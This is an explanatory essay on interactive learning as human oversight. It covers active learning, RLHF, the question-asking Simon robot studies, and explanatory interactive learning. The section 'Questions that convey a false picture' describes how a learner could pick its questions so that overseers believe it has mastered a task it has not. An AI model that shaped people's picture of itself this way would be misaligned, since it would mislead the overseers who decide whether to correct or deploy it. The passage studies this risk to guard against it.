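# Interactive learning as human oversight: what a learner gains and risks when people answer its questions

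## What it means for a learner to ask, and how asking can serve oversight

Interactive learning is a form of machine learning in which a system and a person exchange information while the system is still training. The *learner* is the system being trained, such as a classifier that sorts e-mail, a robot arm or a language model. The *answerer* is the person who responds to the learner's questions, or a program that stands in for that person in an experiment. A *query* is any question the learner asks the answerer, such as a request to label a photograph.

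People usually build such systems to save labour. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), labelling the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. A second reason is oversight. Someone who sees what a learner asks may be able to work out what it has learned and where it is still unsure, and can then correct or stop it before its errors do damage. The two benefits are separate, since a learner can save the people who answer its questions a great deal of work and still leave them with no idea, or a false idea, of what it now does.

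In *active learning* the learner chooses which examples to ask about, whereas in *passive learning* it is given labelled examples, often a random sample. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, apply the term "active learning" to any agent that seeks out data, such as a rover deciding where to measure, but the narrower sense, in which someone answers the learner's questions, is the one that matters for oversight. Settles illustrates the difference between active and passive learning with 400 artificial data points in two overlapping clouds. Given labels for 30 random points, a simple classifier got 70% of the remaining points right. When it chose the 30 points itself, each time asking about a point whose category it was least sure of, it got 90% right. Most of the random points were far from the boundary between the clouds, where labels taught the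 classifier little. Settles designed the data for this illustration, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to real tasks.

### Kinds of query, and who starts the exchange

The simplest query asks for a label, such as whether a message is spam. The learner can pick the message from a stored pool, decide whether to ask about each message as it arrives, or compose one from scratch. Composing gives the learner the most choice but makes the query hardest to answer. Settles describes an attempt to train a handwriting recogniser this way, in which many of the images the learner generated were hybrids that the human labellers couldn't recognise as any character.

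Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, describe two kinds of query besides the label query. A feature query asks whether some property matters, such as how high a robot holds the salt when it pours. A demonstration query asks the person to perform the task. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues point out in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that demonstrations are concrete and often come naturally to people, but cover few situations and require someone who can do the task. Demonstrations can also misrepresent what the person wants. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, cite findings that people want self-driving cars to take fewer risks than they themselves take when demonstrating driving.

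In a *preference comparison*, the learner shows a person two or more behaviours or texts and asks which is better. This suits tasks in which people can recognise good work but cannot produce or score it. However, the answer is only relative. In an example from Baraka and colleagues, an exoskeleton adjusting to its wearer offers a choice of two gaits. If both are bad, the wearer can hardly compare them, and neither choice would show that both are bad.

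While at work, a learner may ask for permission before it acts, or ask for help from a *mentor*, who shows the action they would take in the current situation. The answer affects what happens next as well as what the learner knows, so such a query can prevent an accident.

Either the learner or the person can start the exchange. Baraka and colleagues distinguish systems in which the robot approaches the person, systems in which the person steps in whenever they see fit, and hybrids of the two. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes Crayons, an early program in which the person leads. The user paints parts of an image as foreground or background, sees at once how the classifier divides up the whole image, and paints again where it went wrong. When the learner leads, the person no longer chooses what to correct, and in one robot experiment teachers found the constant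 stream of questions annoying. This arrangement also limits oversight, because a person who may only answer cannot raise a matter that the learner never brings up.

### How a learner chooses its questions

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit the answers given so far. Each answer rules out the hypotheses that predicted a different one. A good question divides the remaining hypotheses, so that either answer rules out many of them. If they all predict the same answer, the learner can already predict it too and gains nothing from hearing it.

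The *information gain* from a question is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty from hearing the answer. If every surviving hypothesis is equally likely and a fraction p of them predict "yes", the gain is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. An even split gives one bit, the most that a yes/no answer can provide. A split of one to nine gives 0.47 bits, and if all the hypotheses agree, the gain is zero.

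For most realistic models, no computer can list the version space, let alone measure how a question would divide it. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed working with a sample instead. The learner trains a committee of several models on the same answers, each a random draw from the version space. It finds an example that half of them classify one way and half the other, asks about it, retrains the whole committee with the answer, and repeats. As the committee grows, each question comes closer to halving the version space exactly. Small committees often do well enough, and Settles reports good practical results with two or three members.

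The best-known use of human answers in AI today is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which relies on preference comparisons. It trains a system to score well on a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how people would rate a behaviour or text. In the standard form, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the comparisons that people made. Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same title describes three steps for language models: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit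 a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model. A penalty commonly keeps the result close to the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgment and the optimisation can otherwise exploit its weaknesses. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

RLHF can be passive, with people comparing random pairs of texts, or active, with the learner picking the pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the active approach for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which those models disagreed most, a form of query by committee. A typical comparison took a person three to five seconds, and the feedback covered less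 than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. On some tasks, however, this way of choosing pairs made the results worse. Better rules would still be useful, because collecting human data is a critical bottleneck, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

### A filter that asks about a cut-off

A small example shows how much a person can infer from a learner's questions. A website's owners want a filter that removes abusive posts. Another program has already scored every post for severity from 1 to 1,024, and the filter must learn the score at which the owners want removal to begin. All 1,024 cut-offs are equally likely at the start. Suppose the right one is 700 and a moderator answers the filter's questions on the owners' behalf.

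The filter first asks about a post with severity 512. The moderator would keep it, so the cut-off lies between 513 and 1,024, and 512 candidates remain. The filter then asks about a post at 768, which she would remove, and one at 640, which she would keep. The cut-off now lies between 641 and 768, and 128 candidates remain. Seven more questions halve these to one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the tenth answer, about a post at 699, shows that the cut-off is 700. (Seung and colleagues introduce their method with the same puzzle, the guessing game high-low.) In passive learning, a moderator who labelled posts of random severity would need to label about 1,500, on average, to come across both 699 and 700, the only two labels that together fix the cut-off exactly.

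A colleague watching over the moderator's shoulder can place the cut-off between 641 and 768 after three questions and answers, without opening the filter's code. He does not even need all the answers, because a second question at 768 rather than 256 implies that the moderator kept the first post. He may also catch a slip. If the moderator had pressed "remove" by mistake on the third post, the version space would have permanently lost the true cut-off. Each of the seven remaining questions, answered correctly, would then have drawn a "keep", until the filter settled on 640. Seven identical answers in a row would suggest that the search had reached the edge of its remaining range, possibly because an earlier answer was wrong.

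Suppose, though, that the filter also uses the language of the post. An earlier round of training on old removal decisions made it add 100 points to the severity of any Portuguese post, and all ten questions happen to concern English posts. The colleague watches the range narrow to a single number and reasonably concludes that he knows the filter's rule. But the filter will remove a Portuguese post of severity 620 that the moderator would keep. The method of choosing questions does not lead to questions about language, because all 1,024 hypotheses treat language the same way. Another hundred questions about English posts would not help. A feature query about language would expose the problem, but the filter's designers would have had to think of language first.

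### Two flows of information

When a learner asks a person questions, the answers teach the learner, and the questions also inform the person. Habibian and colleagues, who study robots, model this as two sets of beliefs. The robot holds a probability distribution over what the person wants, which it updates on the answers, while the person holds a distribution over what the robot has learned and updates it on the questions. In their model, what the robot has learned has two parts: the behaviour it would now produce on average, and how much that behaviour would vary across its remaining guesses about what the person wants.

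The person answering can misread the learner's questions. Habibian and colleagues imagine a robot that already knows where to stack the dishes and is unsure only how high to carry them. An *informative question*, chosen to teach the learner as much as possible, may offer a choice between a low path that ends in a neat stack and a high path that never stacks the dishes. The answer is useful to the robot, but an onlooker will suppose that the robot is still unsure about stacking. A *revealing question*, chosen to show the answerer what the learner does and does not know, would offer a low path and a high path that both end in a neat stack. The moderator's colleague avoided this mistake only because he knew that the filter always asks about the midpoint. People who do not know how a learner picks its questions have to guess, and different guesses can lead them to different conclusions from the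 same question.

### Labelling machines and supervisors

How much the flow of information towards the person matters depends on the person's role. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, observe that active learning treats people as oracles that supply labels, and assumes that they like being efficient labelling machines. On that view, only accuracy and the number of labels count. They contrast this with systems in which a person decides and the machine assists, as when a physician prescribes steroids for a knee injury and the machine warns that the patient has diabetes. They argue that evaluations of such systems have to consider the effect on the person and on the outcome.

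Oversight of a learner fits neither of their categories neatly. The learner runs the exchange, but the person is its supervisor and must be able to understand the learner, correct it and, if necessary, stop it. Christiano and colleagues already called their answerer a "human overseer", though the overseer could only judge pairs of clips. The choice of view has practical consequences even for the filter. If ten moderators each answer one of its ten questions, the filter learns exactly as fast as before, but no moderator sees the range narrow.

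Any assessment of a question-asking learner therefore has to track four things: human effort, the learner's accuracy, the accuracy of the person's picture of the learner, and the person's power to correct or stop it. The number of answers is only a rough guide to effort. Settles reports that labeling time can vary so much between examples that a learner which ignores the difference may do no better than one that picks at random. An interface that accepts only "keep" and "remove" limits the person's power to correct the learner, because the moderator cannot use it to object to the rule about Portuguese, even if she finds out about it. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could respond however they liked to paper mock-ups of an e-mail classifier. They suggested new features for it to use and changed the weight of old ones, neither of which a yes/no query allows.

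### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with human teachers are the most direct way to measure what people come to believe about a learner and how much its questions tire or annoy them. Baraka and colleagues see a gap between these short-term studies and real use, and call for longer studies. Mathematical results show what must happen when their assumptions hold. For example, ten questions are certain to find the filter's cut-off if the moderator answers truthfully and the rule depends only on severity, but this is no longer guaranteed if the moderator makes a mistake.

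In experiments with simulated answerers, a program that already has the correct answers replaces the person. Researchers can repeat these experiments cheaply, count queries and measure learner accuracy precisely. But the program doesn't simulate boredom or the impression a person forms of the learner, and Baraka and colleagues judge that simulated teachers are still far from capturing human behaviour. Christiano and colleagues used both paid contractors and a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so their results can be used to compare real answers with ideal ones.

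Experiments with language models trained on human judgments come closer to the systems that most people now use. They can test whether such training changes how a model behaves towards the people who judge it. Learner accuracy is harder to measure in these experiments than in a game with a score, because people disagree about what makes a text good. Records of systems in use cover conditions that laboratory studies mostly omit, including real stakes, months of work, and people who answer questions while meeting quotas and doing other tasks. These records seldom include a control group, so when a deployed learner does well or badly, its questions are only one possible reason.

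## Experiments with human teachers: what a learner's questions tell them

The moderator's colleague could follow the filter's progress because he knew exactly how it chose its questions. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz proposed that a robot's questions could also help people who know nothing about machine learning follow its progress. They reasoned that an active learner asks about what it is least sure of, so its questions should show a teacher the gaps in its knowledge. The teacher could then give more useful lessons and stop teaching at the right moment.

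### A pilot study with gestures

The robot, Simon, had a head, two arms and ears that could light up in different colours. It sat at a table with 24 paper cut-outs, one for every combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. The teacher put one piece above another and told Simon "this is a house" or "this is not a house", or tested it by asking "is this a house?". There were 24 × 23 = 552 possible pairs. Each concept was a short list of requirements; a "snowman", for instance, was a small circle above a large one. Simon kept a version space of such lists and chose its questions using query by committee.

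Simon could not yet speak, so it asked with gestures. It pointed at the top or bottom piece, looked towards the group of pieces that held the replacement it was requesting, and lit its ears in the replacement's colour. When the teacher tested it on a pair and its hypotheses disagreed, it shrugged. The experimenters told teachers that Simon might try to communicate, but not what any gesture meant.

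Nine people took part in the pilot. Seven taught the version of Simon that asked and shrugged, and two taught a version that did neither. Only two of the seven worked out that the gestures were requests, and Simon's accuracy with them averaged 94% after 20 minutes of teaching. The other five understood little more from the gestures than that Simon needed more examples. One idea was that red ears meant anger. Simon's accuracy with these five was 71%, and they took 32 minutes. The two teachers of the silent version took 25 minutes, and the paper reports Simon's accuracy with them as 80% in one place and 71% in another. On either figure, Simon did no better with teachers who misunderstood its questions than with teachers it didn't question.

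Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures stopped people from teaching systematically. People who taught the silent Simon knew that the teaching depended entirely on them, and they worked through the combinations in order. The five who misread the gestures seemed to assume that Simon was keeping track, and 30% of their examples taught it nothing new, compared with 16% for the silent version. This explanation is plausible, but Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot is far too small to confirm it. They also grouped people afterwards by whether they had understood the gestures, and those who can understand a robot's gestures may simply be better teachers.

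One participant in the pilot followed nearly all of Simon's requests from the start. He taught all four concepts perfectly and was confident that he had. The other eight participants' estimates of how well Simon had learned were unrelated to its actual performance, and some judged a perfectly learned concept to be half finished. But the successful teacher had stopped keeping track of what Simon knew, because Simon seemed to be doing that for him. When the questions stopped, he became sceptical, ran many tests and added unnecessary examples. He judged Simon's learning correctly, but largely because he trusted it to ask about whatever it did not know.

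### Twenty-four teachers and four ways of asking

For the full experiment in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) enabled Simon to speak. It could now say which piece to replace and with what, which removed most of the ambiguity. Each of 24 people taught it four concepts, one in each of four modes. In the silent mode Simon never asked anything, and in the constant mode it made a request after every label. In the occasional mode it made a request only when the last example had taught it nothing, or when more than 80% of all possible pairs would teach it nothing. In the on-request mode it waited until the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" In every mode, teachers could test Simon whenever they liked, and the experimenters told them they did not have to do what it asked.

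The concepts are harder to teach than they look. A "house" in this experiment was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, with both shapes any size. That description fits 16 of the 552 pairs. After seeing one house, Simon could not tell which of the pair's six properties mattered. A skilled teacher can show which ones matter with five examples: the first house, a second house that differs in every property that does not matter, and three near misses that each break one requirement. People rarely teach this way unprompted. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people without instructions fell short of the best strategy in several respects, and that people who used it taught much faster.

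Only 6 of the 24 people taught the silent Simon the exact concept. When Simon asked questions, its final accuracy was higher, more people taught it the exact concept, and it reached that concept after fewer examples. The three asking modes did not differ significantly. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone taught in the silent mode first, or from easier concepts, because each mode had its own. Even so, a quarter is a low success rate in such a small world, which suggests that people easily lose track of which cases they have covered and that a learner's questions can make up for this.

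After each session the teachers estimated what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly. They overestimated Simon when it stayed silent and underestimated it when it asked questions, but their estimates were closer to the truth when it asked. A supervisor would much prefer to underestimate a robot, because that mainly wastes time, while overestimating it leads people to stop teaching early and put it to work with faults. Simon's teachers did waste time in the asking modes. Active learning reduced the number of answers Simon needed, but the teachers carried on after it had learned the concept, so the sessions were not significantly shorter than the silent ones. The number of examples that taught Simon nothing was also roughly equal in all four modes.

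The pattern of estimates could also have arisen because Simon learned more in the asking modes. Teachers cannot overestimate Simon's accuracy on a concept it has learned perfectly, because no estimate can exceed 100%. If teachers had ignored the questions and guessed 90% every time, they would have overestimated a silent Simon that was 75% accurate by 15 points and underestimated an asking Simon that was 100% accurate by only 10. To rule this out, an experiment would have to compare silent and asking robots that had learned equally well. Cakmak and colleagues did not do that, so their study is better evidence that questions improve teaching than that they improve the teacher's understanding of what the robot has learned.

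### Control and refusals

Teachers also rated who had been in charge, from 1 for themselves to 7 for Simon. The constant mode averaged 4.46, close to an equal balance, and teachers felt significantly less in control there than in any other mode. One person found it "really easy because I didn't have to think". Others disliked being bombarded with questions or felt peripheral. Cakmak and colleagues worry that a teacher who lets the robot run the lesson may stop keeping track of what it knows, which the successful teacher in the pilot took care to do. When made to choose between the occasional and on-request modes, two thirds preferred the on-request mode, where they decided when Simon could ask. The rest liked the occasional mode because it took less effort and seemed more balanced.

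Teachers granted a larger share of requests in the constant mode than in the other two, although the experimenters had expected constant questions to provoke the most refusals. Simon's design partly explains this. Simon could ask to change only one piece at a time, so a useful query sometimes took two requests, and the intermediate pair could be one that Simon already knew how to classify. Such pointless requests made up more of the total in the occasional and on-request modes. Most of the requests that teachers refused in the occasional mode were pointless, while in the constant mode they refused a larger share of the useful ones.

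Several teachers caught the pointless requests by building the pair that Simon requested and testing Simon on it instead of labelling it, which showed that Simon could already label it correctly. This is a small example of oversight, because the teachers used their own question to check whether the robot's question was worth answering. But one teacher said that, as a result, he could no longer be sure that Simon was asking for the right examples.

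### A model of what the person infers

Cakmak and colleagues chose each of Simon's queries for its value to Simon and left the teachers to draw their own conclusions. Habibian and colleagues had the robot predict those conclusions and choose its questions accordingly. Their robot asks which of two arm movements the person prefers, and the person can also answer "I don't know".

In the model, each movement ξ has a list of measurable features f(ξ), such as how high the arm carries the dishes and how far from the stack it puts them down. The person values a movement at θ · f(ξ), a weighted sum in which the weights θ express how much each feature matters to them. Someone who wants the dishes carried low has a negative weight on height. The robot is trying to learn these weights, and its belief b_R(θ) is a probability distribution over them.

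A distribution over weights would mean little to a person, so the robot translates it into movements. It draws many possible θ from its belief, works out the best movement for each, and records the average μ and standard deviation σ of every feature across those movements. These numbers form its state, z* = (μ, σ). For example, the robot that is unsure only how high to carry the dishes might have an average distance from the stack of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, and an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

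The person's own distribution, over the states that the robot might be in, is b_H(z). Habibian and colleagues assume that people remember only the last k questions and treat the robot's knowledge as fixed during them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Qₖ | z),

where P(z) is what the person thought beforehand and P(Q | z) is how likely they think a robot in state z would be to ask question Q. For that likelihood the model uses

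P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²),

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and the spread of the features across the two movements in the question. In plain terms, people expect a robot to show roughly what it would do, and to vary only the things it is unsure about.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot offers a low path for the dishes, at height 0.2, that ends in a neat stack, and a high path, at height 0.8, that leaves them a distance of 1 from the stack. Across the two paths, height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3, exactly as in z*. Distance from the stack has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, whereas both are 0 in z*. The squared gap is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the true state gets a relative likelihood of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A state in which the robot is unsure about both stacking and height could match the question perfectly and get 1. If the person began with even odds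 between these two states, and the constants of proportionality are the same for both, they would give 62% to the wrong one after this question and 82% after three such questions. If both paths had ended in a neat stack, they would have given the same percentages to the true state.

### Choosing questions for both sides

The robot then picks the question Q that maximises

I(θ*; q | Q, b_R) + λ · b_H(z*).

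The first term is the information gain about the person's true weights θ* from their answer q. The second is the probability the person will assign to the robot's actual state after seeing the question. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. When λ is zero, the robot chooses questions only for their information gain, like an ordinary active learner, and as λ grows, it eventually chooses them only to reveal its state.

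Both extremes have drawbacks. The informative question about the dishes misleads the person about stacking. At the other extreme, Habibian and colleagues describe two paths that both end in a neat stack and have the same average height, one rising and the other falling. The person sees that the robot is unsure about height, but their choice teaches it nothing about height. (By the formula, two paths with equal average heights have no spread in height, so this illustration relies on people noticing how height changes along each path.) A compromise offers one path that stays low and another that starts high and then comes down to the stack. Both stack the dishes, and the robot still learns something about height from the person's choice.

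Habibian and colleagues also prove that a robot using this objective moves towards purely revealing questions over time. The proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that they always choose the option they truly prefer. An extra answer then never reduces the robot's information, but it adds less than it would have earlier. The first term, information gain, therefore shrinks towards zero, and the second term eventually determines which question the robot asks. The questions shift from mostly teaching the robot to mostly informing the person, without designers having to schedule the change.

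The theorem does not show whether the robot has learned the right thing. Habibian and colleagues point out that a robot can become certain and be wrong because the person answered several questions badly or has since changed their mind. They argue that revealing questions matter even more in that case. Both movements in the question will match the behaviour the robot has settled on, so the person can see the mistake. But the person cannot correct it by answering. If the two movements are the same, choosing either one or saying "I don't know" leaves the robot's belief unchanged. The person needs some other means of control, such as restarting the lesson or refusing to put the robot to work.

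### Surveys and simulations

The model predicts that people who watch revealing questions can say what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues tested this with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that had three preferences to learn: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. After every three questions, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood). When only height was unsettled, the ratings averaged 2.7 for height, 4.7 for the ball and about 4.2 for the bowl. When height and the ball were both unsettled, they averaged about 2.2 for each of those and 3.6 for the bowl. The differences between settled and unsettled preferences were significant in both cases (p < 0.001).

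People can therefore understand questions that a robot has chosen to be easy to understand. The survey did not include ordinary informative questions, so it cannot show whether people misread those. Participants were also given a list of the three preferences and only had to rate each one. An overseer who has to think of the possible gaps unaided has a harder job.

A follow-up survey of another 50 people compared questions that showed the robot's state on every preference at once with questions that dealt with one preference at a time. Neither kind did significantly better (p = 0.66). Although the robot had mastered the bowl, the bowl scored only 3.4 with one kind and 3.7 with the other, not far above the midpoint of the scale. Habibian and colleagues expect that questions about every preference at once may stop working when there are more than three preferences.

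In the simulations that followed, 100 artificial users with random preferences each answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. The table below shows the averages for the arm after the last question. Lower is better in every column, and regret is how much worse the robot's behaviour was than what the user wanted.

| How the robot chose its questions | Error in the user's picture of the robot | Regret | Share of "I don't know" answers |
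|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative only | 0.73 | under 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Both (λ = 1) | 0.39 | under 0.01 | 33% |

Compared with random questions, purely informative questions didn't help the simulated users learn more about the robot, and purely revealing questions didn't help the robot learn faster. The combined method came close to the best result on both measures.

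The column on the user's picture is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated users drew their conclusions with the same formula that the robot used to choose its questions. A robot that optimised the formula was almost bound to do well. The column on regret is better evidence, because the simulated users' answers did not depend on what they believed about the robot. It indicates that a modest amount of revealing need not slow learning down, but a large amount does. Raising λ from 1 to 100 raised regret from 0.001 to 0.020, about the level of random questions. The simulations also tested memory, and users who remembered only the latest question never improved their picture of the robot, while remembering three was enough.

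### Two studies with a real arm

Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects. They taught each task twice, once with purely informative questions and once with the combined method, without knowing which was which. After eight questions they filled in a survey, and then the arm performed what it had learned. On a 7-point scale, they rated the combined method 5.2 for revealing what the robot had learned, against 3.1 for informative questions. They rated it 5.0 against 3.7 for focusing on specific parts of the task, and also found its questions easier to answer (p < 0.01 for all three). They rated the learned behaviour 5.9 with the combined method and 5.5 with informative questions, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

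The movements in the combined method's questions also came closer to the robot's learned behaviour as the session went on, as the proof predicts. The p-values for the ratings overstate the evidence, because the statistical tests treat repeated ratings from the same ten people as if they were independent. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in learned behaviour is also weak evidence that the robot learned equally well both ways. People may also feel that a robot has shown them what it has learned and still be quite wrong about it.

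A second study, with ten new people, tested what participants actually believed. In a sorting task the arm had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from ever learning about the cup, whatever answers people gave. After 12 questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, from 1 to 7. According to Habibian and colleagues, people who had seen the combined method's questions recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. Those ratings averaged 6.1 for the shelf and 6.6 for the position. With informative questions they averaged 4.5 and 4.2, although the robot had learned both. (The paper's appendix repeats the figures for another survey item in the row for the cup, so it gives no usable average for the preference that matters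 most.)

In the other task, stacking dishes, participants could stop teaching and deploy the robot after any question, up to a limit of 12. The robot usually met the researchers' regret threshold for readiness after two to four questions. With the combined method, people deployed it after about six. With informative questions, they never became confident enough to deploy it early and answered all 12. One of the ten participants kept changing their preferences, which broke an assumption of the proof and made it unclear when the robot was ready.

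These are the most practical results in the study, and they fit what happened with Simon. In both experiments, when a robot asked questions only to learn, people kept teaching it after it had finished learning. They may have thought that it was still asking because it still didn't know. Such doubt is not much use to a supervisor, even if it seems safe, because it does not depend on what the robot knows and so cannot help the supervisor tell which faults to correct. In the sorting task, informative questions left people near the middle of the scale even on preferences that the robot had mastered.

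However, neither task required participants to reject a robot that looked ready but was not. In the sorting task, the robot had a gap, but its state registered the gap, so its questions could reveal it, and nobody had to decide whether to deploy the robot. In the stacking task, the robot was usually ready within four questions, well before people deployed it. The study does not measure how often revealing questions would lead people to deploy a faulty robot too soon, which is the error that oversight most needs to prevent.

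### Questions that convey a false picture

In all of these experiments the robot's questions reflected its actual state, but the method does not require this. The revealing term is b_H(z*), the probability that the person gives to the true state. If a designer replaces z* with a false state z′, the robot will search just as efficiently for questions that make people believe z′. Suppose a robot is unsure about both stacking and height but only offers pairs of paths that end in a neat stack. On the invented numbers above, a person who starts at even odds will be 82% sure after three questions that the robot has mastered stacking.

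This can happen without anyone intending it. If the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is too low, z* is already false, and the method will convey that overconfidence as convincingly as it can. The online surveys show that people form definite beliefs about a robot from a few questions alone. This helps oversight when the questions accurately reflect the robot's state, but it also makes people easier to mislead when the questions are inaccurate.

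Letting the person choose some of the tests is one protection against a robot that selects its questions to give a false impression, because the robot cannot control which cases the person checks. Simon's teachers could try it on any of the 552 pairs, and the arm in the first in-person study performed its learned movement at the end of every lesson. But the option to test is not enough by itself, since teachers in Simon's silent mode could test it as often as they liked and still overestimated it. The robot's questions may be most useful as a guide to where to test, provided that people also try some cases the robot did not ask about.

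It is also unclear how well the results carry over to more complicated learners. Three preferences give a state of six numbers, which a person can follow from three remembered questions. A household robot might have hundreds of features, and nobody can yet sum up a language model's behaviour in a short list of measurements. The model also uses a single formula for how everyone interprets a question, but people in the pilot with Simon interpreted the same gestures in several ways. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023) found that real users also teach in a variety of ways, and concluded that the constrained set-ups researchers normally use are inadequate for testing such robots.

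### Successors

Some participants in Habibian and colleagues' studies said they did not know which part of a question to focus on. A simple remedy is to tell them. People seem to like questions that name a feature. Georgia Tech reported that 72% of participants in a later study by Cakmak and Thomaz called feature queries the smartest kind. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot infer which features a person's demonstrations had neglected, name them in ordinary language and ask for new demonstrations. The robot learned people's preferences better this way than with random queries or passive learning.

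A second paper by the same team, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces the new demonstrations with preference comparisons and cites Habibian and colleagues on making learning transparent. Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry a cup of coffee, with and without a sentence that named the feature the robot was unsure about. With the sentence, the robot learned more from ten answers per task, and people rated the purpose of its questions as clearer (p = 0.026). The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the sentence was always true. They did not ask participants what they thought the robot had learned, so the study cannot show whether people's understanding of the robot became more accurate.

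## Experiments with explained questions, and the errors no question reaches

A question without an explanation shows a person where a learner is unsure, but not why it predicts what it does. A learner can give right answers because of an accident in its training data, and someone who checks only the answers will not notice. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which the learner explains its prediction whenever it asks a question, and the person can correct the explanation as well as the answer.

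### Correcting a reason

In each round, the learner picks an example it expects to learn from, as in ordinary active learning. It then shows the person the example, the label it would give and the features behind that label. The person corrects whatever is wrong, and the learner retrains.

Teso and Kersting find the features with LIME, a program that can explain individual predictions of any classifier. LIME makes many variants of the example, for instance by leaving words out of a document, and records how the classifier labels each one. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily. The explanation consists of the few features with the largest weights. This explanation is an approximation that holds only near that example. Because the variants are random, LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction on different runs.

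If the label and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing, and if the label is wrong, they correct it, as in any active learning. Explanations also let them correct a wrong reason behind a right label. Suppose a spam filter correctly marks "Claim your prize before Friday" as spam, and its explanation highlights "prize" and "Friday". The person crosses out "Friday". The program then makes copies of the message, called counterexamples, with other words in that place, such as "Claim your prize before Monday" and "Claim your prize before noon", labels them all as spam and adds them to the training data. In a classifier that adds up word weights, "Friday" would make no difference if it had the same weight as the words that replace it. The counterexamples push the classifier towards equal weights but don't guarantee them, because training only requires each copy to fall on the correct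 side of the boundary, not to get the same score.

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the correction step on 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture had a small grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the patch's shade randomised, raised the test score to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. However, the corrections came from a program that knew where every patch was and corrected every training picture, whereas a person would correct far fewer pictures, and less reliably.

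In a second experiment, two rules for classifying small coloured grids fitted every available example, so no number of labels could show which one was intended. Corrected explanations steered one type of classifier towards whichever rule the simulated person had in mind, but had little effect on another type, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch three short lessons in which a program learned to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels. All three lessons used the same images, predictions and labels, and the last two predictions were correct. Without explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. That number rose to 11 when explanations showed the program settling on the correct rule, and fell to 2 when they showed it still relying on the wrong pixels at the end.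 The students could therefore use explanations to tell whether correct predictions came from the correct rule, at least when they knew that rule and the images were this small.

### What people do with the explanations

These students only watched, but in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 people on Mechanical Turk trained a model themselves to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve people saw only the model's questions, twelve also saw its prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most. Everyone answered 20 questions from a model that had barely started learning and 20 from one that had already learned from 200 correct answers, in random order. The table shows the averages for the early model, then the late one.

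| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Trust in the model (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55%, then 48% | 67%, then 54% | 3.1, then 3.0 |
| Question and prediction | 58%, then 56% | 62%, then 59% | 3.8, then 2.7 |
| Question, prediction and reasons | 63%, then 60% | 63%, then 55% | 2.4, then 3.0 |

The explanations did not make the models more accurate. In every group, the early model finished at 64% to 67% accuracy and the late model at about 80%. But the explanations did affect trust, since only the people who saw them trusted the late model more than the early one. These people trusted the late model no more than those who saw only the questions did. The benefit was that they distrusted the weaker early model, which is the kind of warning an overseer most needs. However, participants only rated their trust and never had to decide whether to use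 a model.

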